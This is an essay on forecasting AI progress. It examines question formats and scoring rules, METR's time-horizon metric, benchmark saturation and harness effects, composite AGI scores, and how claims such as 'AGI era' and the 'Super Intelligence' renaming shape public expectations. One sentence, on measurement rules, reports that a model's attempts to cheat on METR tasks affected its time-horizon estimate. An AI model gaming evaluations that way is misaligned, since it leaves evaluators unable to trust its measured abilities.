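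In 1999, the psychologists Peter Juslin, Pia Wennerholm and Henrik Olsson found that people answering general-knowledge questions were much more overconfident when they had to give a range that would probably contain the right number than when they judged how likely a statement was to be true. This suggests that continuous questions may have a bias of their own. But the result may not carry over to AI forecasts, because people can't look up a future benchmark score as they can the answer to a general-knowledge question.

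A fair test would randomly assign forecasters from one pool to three question formats. One group would give a full distribution for, say, the best score on an exam at the end of 2027. A second would give the probability that the score reaches a stated threshold by then, and a third would give a distribution for the date on which it does. All three answers imply a probability that the score reaches the threshold by the end of 2027. Asking everyone all three questions on the same day would cost less, but many people would adjust their later answers to fit their first.

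The researchers would have to set the thresholds in advance and spread them out. A threshold that nobody expects AI to reach makes forecasters look accurate, because nearly all of them will say "no" and be right.

The organisers would then need one score for all the formats. They could calculate what each person's answer implies at every threshold and average the Brier scores. Taken over every possible threshold, this becomes the *continuous ranked probability score*:

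CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − I(x ≥ y)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result is at most x, y is the actual result, and I(x ≥ y) is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each x, the squared term is the Brier score for the binary question "Will the result be at most x?" The formula adds up these scores across all values of x, and a lower total is better.

Suppose the exam has thresholds of 50, 60 and 70 marks. The first group's distributions imply chances of 84%, 50% and 16% of reaching them, and the binary group gives 75%, 40% and 20%. If the best result is 64 marks, the first group has the better average Brier score, at 0.10 compared with 0.15. If the result is 58 marks, the binary group has the better score, at 0.09 compared with 0.10. A difference of six marks on one exam can therefore change which format appears more accurate.

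So the test would need many quantities, and more forecasters wouldn't make up for too few quantities. As with the AI Impacts date questions, fast progress would favour whichever format draws out bolder forecasts. The organisers should therefore run the test over several years and include subjects where progress has disappointed, such as carbon capture. They would also need firm rules for measuring each quantity. For example, METR (2026) found that its time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

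Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. Randomising the question format would add little to the cost of such a tournament. The results wouldn't settle which format is better for forecasts of AGI decades ahead, and Sarma and colleagues consider extending these methods to distant dates an unsolved problem.

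A quicker version of the experiment could use AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this extends to other kinds of question. An AI system can forecast hundreds of quantities in each format, using separate sessions so that it doesn't remember its earlier answers. People would still have to repeat the experiment, but only part of it, because few would have the patience to give careful distributions for 300 benchmark scores.

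## What can continuous measures hide?

METR's time horizon is reported in hours, which can hide how much it depends on which tasks METR chose, how long people took to complete them and what success rate counts. Other researchers could make different, equally reasonable choices and report a very different number for the same model.

### How METR gets from tasks to hours

For most of 2026, METR used version 1.1 of its task collection, which has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from seconds to about 30 hours. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

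METR measures how long a task is by paying skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. According to Fithian, about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's figure instead.

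METR then has the AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task and p is the model's chance of completing it, the curve is

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

A better model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p = 0.5, which makes the left side zero, so log₂ t = α / β. At the 80% horizon, the left side is log 4, so log₂ t = (α − log 4) / β.

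METR doesn't use release dates in this calculation. It adds them afterwards, when it plots each model's horizon against the model's release date. The exponential trend METR found is therefore not built into the method.

### One model, several horizons

When METR released its results for GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) summarised them as task lengths of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. A newspaper could accurately report either figure as the length of task that GPT-5 can do.

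These two figures also determine β, which is about 0.56. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cut GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%. Extending the same curve gives a 90% horizon of about 9 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, though the 99% figure is little more than a guess. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace.

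The choice of success rate can also change which company is ahead. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes.

For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, a difference of about 2.5 doublings. If that ratio holds for later models, a headline that omits the success rate hides the delay between reaching a milestone at 50% success and reaching it at 80%. That delay would be about nine months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 17 months if it doubles every seven.

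### What "27 hours" means

The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 is the time a person would need, not how long a model can work unattended. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An agent could also work for 27 hours without having a long horizon. METR, for example, counts a list of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the list. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

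A 50% success rate across a set of tasks can hide large differences in how reliably a model completes each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can recognise a correct answer and is willing to try repeatedly could therefore get up to two thirds of such tasks done. If the first attempt has to work every time, they could rely on GPT-5 only for the third it always completes, and would need to know in advance which tasks those are.

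The comparison is with people who are new to the project. METR suggests picturing a new employee or a freelancer, because the professionals it pays have never seen the code. An engineer who had worked on the same system for years might finish a "27-hour" task much sooner.

Most jobs are also messier than METR's tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks and are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But the 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

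Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the choice of tasks matters a great deal. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure, although the two organisations may have tested different models or timed the work differently. The agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for *inference*, the process of running a trained model.

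Naam finds an even larger gap at an 80% success rate. He uses OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and similar data from Google to estimate horizons of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the same models, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as the Google one.

Some of this gap may come from the comparison itself, since Naam's benchmark-based horizons are probably too high. Real assignments may also include jobs that nobody could finish, an objection he considers. But if the factor of 33 is right, the gap is about five doublings. Even if horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, which Naam doubts, they would take a year and a half to catch up.

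### Is the trend more reliable than the level?

Few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the best models of 2026. In its February progress report, METR (2026) said that the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. Even the larger collection had only 19 software tasks that took longer. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

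METR's best estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. That is 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace, so METR couldn't tell whether Opus 4.6 was a typical model for early 2026 or one from several months later. This is part of the reason capabilities are "getting harder to measure", as Kinniment and colleagues put it in the title of their report.

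Estimates agree more on how fast horizons are growing than on how long they are. In the reanalysis of METR's data that allowed for uncertainty in the human times, ErnestScribbler tried several variations, and none changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves changed more. For example, they rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its average. METR suspects that its horizons are instead too long, because professionals who knew the project would probably be faster than the people it timed.

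Errors like these change the doubling time unless they affect short and long tasks about equally. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

Fithian's analysis also suggests that METR's chart may be a good record of growing ability on the tested tasks, even if the hours on its vertical axis are wrong. His statistical model gives each AI system a general ability score, based on which tasks it completes, and then converts that score into a time horizon. After rescaling, the ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than his own horizons did.

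Hours may become a less meaningful measure as horizons get longer. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project is fairly easy to divide. A system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much longer projects by splitting them up. She thinks this probably won't work fully, since working out how to divide a six-month project might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. With no change in the project or the AI, a month-long project would then count as a one-week task if a team could finish it in a week.

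### When a new version stretches the scale

METR's revision of its task collection from version 1.0 to 1.1 seems to have changed the measured pace of progress as well as the horizons. The evidence comes from Costa's August 2026 audit of whether public data can support dated AI forecasts. The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa selected its 62 AI systems, so its percentages don't describe the whole field.

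For seven systems that METR had measured with both versions, Costa fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If the slope b were 1, the revision would have multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the doubling time unchanged. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a tenfold increase on the old version becomes a sixteenfold increase on the new one.

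The change affects forecasts that extend the trend, because a doubling every seven months on the old version becomes one every 5.8 months on the new version, even though the models are the same. The confidence interval for the new figure runs from 5.0 to 6.9 months, so the effect could be large or almost nothing. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 31 systems, not seven.

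He also compared six systems on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with more answer options. The slope was 0.98 when he converted the scores to log-odds, 1.31 when he used plain percentages and 1.98 when he used the logarithms of the percentages. Someone could conclude that the harder test preserved the differences between systems or nearly doubled them, depending on which form of the scores he used, a choice few readers would notice.

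Costa originally wanted to forecast AI capabilities from the amount of computation used in training, but he gave up because only seven of his 62 systems had both a published estimate of training computation and a METR horizon. All 35 systems with publicly available trained parameters had a computation estimate, but none had a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but only eight had a computation estimate. More testing alone won't fill this gap, because companies decide whether to disclose how they trained their models.

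The data also come from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's tasks favour a certain kind of model, all 52 results will share that bias, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it. Costa doesn't blame METR, whose openness about its methods and failures made his audit possible. A second organisation could address the problem by measuring many of the same models with different tasks.

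### Twelve scores for one model

Test conditions can change a score by more than several years of progress would. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The two scores that ARC Prize highlights for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses features OpenAI designed for the model, also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. They therefore don't isolate the effect of the harness. The full results do:

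| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the standard harness to the adapter raises the score by 36 percentage points at maximum effort and by 80 points at low effort. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

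OpenAI had already found this effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of one game once the company turned on the same two features. With the official harness, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level.

The higher scores may be the better guide to what customers can do, since a company that buys access to GPT-6 Astra can turn on these features too. At maximum effort, the test also cost less with the adapter ($17,332) than with the standard harness ($26,098). The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same simple interface. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now plans to publish both scores.

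With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. It excludes people who gave up, as METR's task times do, so "better than the typical human" here means better than the typical human who completed the level.

### Floors and ceilings

A benchmark is informative only while models score between zero and full marks. According to the programmer Simon Willison, ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%.

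Near zero, a continuous score hides progress much as a distant threshold does. GPT-5.5 may have been much closer than earlier models to understanding the games, but the scale had almost no room to show it. Near the maximum, the score *saturates*. In the table above, reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness but by only about 3 points with the adapter. Even a far better model could improve on the best result by no more than a tenth of a point.

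A saturated benchmark can make it look as if AI has stopped improving. A trend fitted to the scores will show rapid growth and then a flat line, but the line flattens because the scores have nearly reached the test's maximum. At that point, a forecaster can learn little more from the metric than from a yes-or-no question that has already resolved to "yes".

The usual response is to write a harder test. ARC Prize is working on ideas for its next one, and METR added much longer tasks in November. Each replacement makes room to measure further progress but interrupts the series that forecasters want to extend. METR's measure can saturate too, because although hours have no fixed maximum, METR can't measure far beyond its longest tasks. Fithian also warns that the relationship between human time and difficulty may not stay the same for longer tasks. Going from 30 hours to 300 might be unusually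 easy or unusually hard for AI.

### Putting AGI on a percentage scale

Combining many tests into one index makes saturation less of a problem, because researchers can add new tests as scores on old ones near the maximum. But somebody has to decide how much each test counts.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses statistics to place many benchmarks on a common scale, by comparing how the same models do on different tests. Fithian notes that the resulting scale has no natural unit. A reader can picture a two-hour task but not an index value of 150. The index also depends on which benchmarks people have built. Epoch AI, for example, found a recent acceleration in three metrics mostly about programming and mathematics but not in a fourth, WeirdML V2, which had only about a year of earlier data. An index made mostly of coding tests would show a different trend from one made mostly of tests like WeirdML.

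Researchers can also choose the weights by judgement. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided this into ten areas, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, and gave each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

Equal weights imply a judgment that memory matters exactly as much as mathematics, and dividing one area in two would double its weight relative to the others. Averaging also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with full marks in nine areas that couldn't store any new memories would score 90%, although it would be useless for many jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case themselves. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give the same system a zero.

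GPT-6 Astra's results show how much the weights can matter. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores that OpenAI reported for it, including these five:

| Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

With equal weights, the average is 66%. It rises to 78% if FrontierMath gets half the weight and the other four share the rest, and falls to 57% if AutomationBench gets half instead. Nobody has proposed any of these averages as an AGI score, but each would look equally precise in a headline.

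It is also unclear what 100% would mean. AGI Society says that no test of AGI is generally accepted. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, a system needs 100% to match a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. A score of 80% would therefore fall short on the first scale but count as strong evidence of generality on the second. HLMI and FAOL require a system to do every job more cheaply than people, but neither of these scales does.

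A percentage also encourages people to estimate how much time is left. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reaches 100% in early 2029. But each area can add at most ten points, so a system needs full marks in all ten to score 100%. The 100% mark is therefore a milestone with conjunctive criteria, and the average could rise steadily for years and then stop at 90% if systems still scored zero in one area.

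Costa argues against using any single AGI score. He reviewed 16 ways of evaluating AI, including reliability, cost, users' preferences and experiments in real workplaces, and concluded that they measure different things. Some won't necessarily improve as AI becomes more capable. A stronger model may not be better at refusing dangerous requests, for example, so if a safety score were added to a capability score, the total could stay the same while both scores changed.

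His alternative is to publish each measure with the conditions that produced it. In his notation, a score depends on the model, the benchmark and its version, how the tester prompts the model, how much computation the model may use, who or what judges the answer, and the date. These details define what a number measures, much as resolution criteria define what a yes-or-no question asks. Changing one can move a forecast, just as rewording a milestone can.

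A metric also depends on wording, even when a headline reduces it to a number. METR's "27 hours" means that the best public model METR tested would have a 50% chance of completing a task that would take skilled people new to the project 27 hours. These tasks are mostly in software and have checkable answers.

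## How do milestone words shape what the public expects?

Anyone can look up the tasks and methods behind METR's figure of 27 hours. In September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Nobody could check these much bigger claims in the same way because, according to AGI Society, neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

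### How a tentative claim became a headline

Brockman was most careful in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" because people have their own definitions. OpenAI had once expected everyone to recognise the moment AGI arrived, but he said it hadn't worked out that way. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting how other people would use the word, and he left open whether Astra qualifies.

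Brockman was bolder at the press briefing before the launch. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes a report by the journalist Frederic Lardinois, in which Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler predicted that every headline would use that quote, and Axios did use it.

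AGI Society quotes a firmer statement from Brockman, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but in the Stratechery interview it links to, his remarks about AGI are more tentative. He may well have said it elsewhere, since Axios also reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Still, what readers believe OpenAI's president thinks depends a great deal on which of these statements they saw.

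Huang's claim is even harder to interpret because he had made it before. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he first said AGI was here in March 2026, and pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. On an earnings call in late August, he called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Less than two weeks later, he announced its arrival again. If AGI arrived in March, Astra can't have brought it about. The headline of Revell (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, accurately attributes the claim to Huang, but a reader still can't tell which meaning he intended.

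OpenAI could have used the definition in its own 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People could still have disagreed about much of that wording, but they would at least have known to compare Astra with human workers across many jobs. Brockman instead appealed to what most people mean by AGI, which nobody had measured.

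### Comparing Astra with older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a journal and a conference on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Since no test of AGI is generally accepted, it didn't say whether Astra was AGI. It concluded that Astra's scores were evidence of several abilities people associate with general intelligence, and that nobody had tested the model on others.

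Astra had no result on even the most famous test, Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person. AGI Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models for that test and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain through its design. The list also includes Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which Astra could not attempt without a robot because the machine has to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee.

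Astra's best result was a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with one of two harnesses, but ARC Prize warns that a top score on that test isn't proof of AGI.

A different model may have achieved something bigger. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. Outside experts had not yet scrutinised the proof when AGI Society was written. AGI Society points out that when abilities are spread across several systems, no single system necessarily has them all. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI requires a "unified" system for the same reason. A member of the public who heard in one week that AGI had arrived and that AI had solved a great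 mathematical problem could easily assume that the same model was behind both.

Critics rejected the claim for different reasons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had already proposed, which was the most useful reply because both sides could check it. TechSpot noted that Astra trailed Anthropic's Claude on some benchmarks.

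Siegler admired the technical progress but objected that nothing would change overnight. He joked that AGI was here and his computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport. His complaint is compatible with what Brockman said, because Brockman was talking about what a model can do and Siegler about its effects on ordinary life, which may come years later. But the phrase "AGI era" encourages people to expect both at once, as Siegler suspected.

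### When AGI was a term in a contract

By September 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft no longer contained its AGI clause, which in its later form required an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI. Brockman told reporters at the launch that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, and Stratechery's interviewer also understood that the term had been removed from the agreement.

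While the clause existed, a declaration of AGI could cost Microsoft money, so Microsoft had a reason to dispute a weak one. Now OpenAI's president can welcome the world to the AGI era without an expert panel's agreement. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it. That may be too cynical, since people also speak more freely about what they believe when no contract depends on it. Either way, the public can learn less from an announcement of AGI now than it could have a year earlier, when others had the power and motive to contest it.

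### An order that renames all AI

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI (The White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but not existing rules, contracts and grants.

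The order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean anything American law already defines as artificial intelligence. Giella (2026) quotes that legal definition in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives set by people. Spam filters and programs that recommend films both fit this definition.

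Forecasters use "superintelligence" for something far more capable. One technology executive told Giella that superintelligence "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field", which is close to how the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used the word. Superintelligence in this sense is a milestone beyond AGI, whereas superintelligence in the government's sense has existed for decades.

In July 2025, more than a year before Astra, Trump had already asked for a new name for AI because he disliked the old one. "I find that too artificial. I can't stand it," he said, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. The renaming didn't follow from any finding that AI had crossed a threshold, though the order does cite progress, saying that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used. The White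 House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds, in Stanciuc's summary, that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

The two meanings are spelled differently. The industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalised words. Nobody can hear that difference in a speech, and journalists dropped it almost at once. The headline of Giella's own article uses one word, and so does the summary of *AI by any other name?*, an analysis by the lawyer Dickey published the day after the order. Dickey warns that the change creates a terminology problem for people who manage companies' AI rules, even though the legal definitions stay the same for now.

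Giella's report shows how confusing the result can be. The State Department calls Pax Silica, an AI supply chain agreement, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. The White House has launched a competition for children to explore super intelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that people would struggle to keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence. Sanders means future systems, but under the order's definition his ban would also cover existing software such as spam filters.

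Some politicians have refused to adopt the new term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use SI only for a leading language model that was "close to" or past the "high bar of super intelligence." His usage would reserve a separate term for the more distant milestone, although "close to" is vague enough to cause confusion.

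The confusion may not last, because the order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. A new definition could restore a high bar or put the low one into law.

Forecasters can easily limit the damage. A question about when superintelligence will arrive should already define it, and one extra sentence can exclude the government's usage. Questions that depend on announcements need more care. Suppose someone had asked in 2025 whether a federal agency would announce funding for superintelligence before 2030. The Energy Department has since announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", which satisfies the wording but has little to do with what the question was meant to measure. Historical comparisons will suffer too. Anyone who counts mentions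 of superintelligence in federal documents to gauge official concern will find a sudden rise in October 2026 that reflects an instruction about which word to use.

### What a headline leaves out

Most forecasts lose their definitions less dramatically, through the small cuts journalists have to make to shorten them. For example, most write-ups of the AI Impacts surveys give only the date for HLMI, although the other main milestone, FAOL, has a much later one. Several academic papers also mention only HLMI, including a 2024 review of arguments for catastrophic risk from AI by the philosophers Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini.

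PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* is more thorough than most, since it gives both dates. Even so, a good deal changed between the questionnaire and the article:

| | In the survey | In the PYMNTS article |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | "Human-level intelligence" in the headline, a fuller definition in the text |
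| Probability by 2047 | 50% | "Could arrive" in the headline, 50% in the text |
| Date of the forecasts | October 2023 | Not given; researchers released the survey "this month" |
| Every occupation automatable | 50% by 2116 | Not expected until 2116, because society changes slowly |

The headline sets a lower standard, because a machine that only matched people would count as human-level without being better or cheaper at anything. It also doesn't show how old the forecasts are. The journal version of the survey came out in 2025, two years after the researchers answered, and reasoning models appeared in between.

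The last row matters most. PYMNTS explains the gap between 2047 and 2116 as a "long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". But Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility in both cases, and don't know why the dates differ. The mistaken explanation is more reassuring and easier to believe than the true one, which is that similar people gave very different answers to similar questions. It would lead readers to think that experts expect society to have about 70 years to adjust after machines can do everything, but the survey contains no such forecast.

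Abbreviations cause similar trouble when sources define them differently. The AI Futures Project's 2030 date for HLMI counts only cognitive tasks, so a reporter who compared it with the survey's 2047 could wrongly announce that experts now expected human-level AI 17 years sooner.

These problems can be fixed in little space. The headline "Researchers give even odds that machines could do every task by 2047" is only three words longer than the PYMNTS headline, and it restores the probability and most of the milestone. It still leaves out the second date, which the first paragraph could supply.

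### Does any of this change what people believe?

It is much harder to show that vague public statements about AI affect people's expectations than to show that the statements are vague. Because the AI Impacts surveys assigned question wordings at random, they show that wording changes answers, but the respondents were researchers answering a question they had just read. The surveys don't show whether a headline changes what a reader expects a month later.

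The closest experiments concern the name of the technology. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in which people judged automated decision-making systems described with terms such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or "computer program". The term used changed how complex people thought the systems were and how they evaluated them, including how much they trusted them. This is good evidence that a label alone can change what people think a system is like, but it doesn't show that a label changes when they expect a milestone.

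An experiment on climate opinion suggests how the federal renaming might affect the public. In 2011, Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz reported asking 2,267 Americans whether they thought the planet was warming. Half of the questionnaires called this "global warming" and the other half "climate change". Among Republicans, 44% agreed that "global warming" was happening, while 60% agreed that "climate change" was. About 87% of Democrats agreed with either wording.

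"Super Intelligence" could easily become a partisan term in the same way. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, and the best-known refusals to switch terms have come from Democrats. If it does, a poll about the risks of super intelligence would partly measure what people think of Trump. This is a prediction that nobody seems to have tested.

The only polling behind the new name is a vote Trump held among his followers on Truth Social. Stanciuc reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" and the rest to "superior intelligence". A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, but these voters chose to take part, and they couldn't vote to keep the old name. The vote also doesn't show what they thought the words meant.

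Surveys of when the public expects advanced AI have their own problem with definitions. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults in June 2018 how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance by 2028. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey had given a milestone of the same name a 50% chance by 2061.

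The public's forecast was apparently more than 30 years earlier than the experts', but this gap doesn't measure how much more optimistic the public was, because the two groups were asked about different milestones. Zhang and Dafoe asked the public when machines would do *almost* all economically relevant tasks better than the *median* person. The experts were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The public's milestone is easier, so it should come first, perhaps by many years.

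In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an eight-hour time horizon, and the public's median date was seven years later than the experts', the opposite order from the earlier survey. This may be because people can imagine something like today's chatbots when they read a phrase such as "high-level machine intelligence", but not when they read a number of hours. The two surveys were eight years apart and asked about very different things, though, so this is only a guess.

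Financial markets offer a measure of expectations that doesn't depend on how a pollster words a question. If people expected AI to make them much richer soon, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push up inflation-adjusted interest rates. Roytburg reports that economists would look to those rates for signs of an approaching boom, and that markets barely reacted to Huang's announcement. Investors may have thought he was wrong, or that he had told them nothing new. Either way, the word "AGI" did little to change their expectations. People who don't follow such news for a living may take the word more literally.

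A survey could settle part of this cheaply. Researchers could show half of a random sample a short news item saying that AGI has arrived, and the other half the same item with a plain description of what the new model can do. Both groups would then answer a concrete question, such as whether AI will be able to do their own job within five years. Each group would need about 1,600 people to give the survey an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, assuming about half of people say yes. A second questionnaire a month later would show whether any effect had lasted. The same design would work for "super intelligence", with respondents' political party recorded in advance.

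### The case for loose words

People can still learn something true from vague milestones. Someone who knew nothing about AI in September 2026 except the phrase "AGI era" would have correctly concluded that the technology had become much more capable. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, researchers reading the same definition of HLMI moved their combined date 13 years earlier. A reader who remembers only that experts now expect human-level AI sooner has understood the main news, even if she couldn't define "human-level".

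Attention-grabbing, imprecise claims might even make the public's expectations more accurate, because people who underestimate the pace of AI may read an exaggerated headline but not a careful one. The public's median forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was already too low before that survey closed.

This argument works better for the direction of change than for its size or timing. A student can't tell from "sooner than we thought" whether to train for a particular job, and a legislator can't tell from it whether a law can wait until next year. Loose words can also lose their effect. A person who hears in March and again in September that AGI has arrived, and sees little difference in her own life, may pay less attention to the next announcement, even if that one matters. No study has shown this happening with AI, but it is at least as plausible as the hopeful version.

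Brockman's phrase "most people's AGI threshold" describes something pollsters could measure. Every six months, they could ask a random sample of people whether any existing AI system counts as AGI by their own definition, and publish the share who say yes. That share would be a continuous metric of how people use the term, but a poor measure of AI itself, because people may raise their standards as they get used to better systems. Asking the same few questions each time about whether AI can do particular jobs would help show whether the technology had changed or only the meaning of the word.
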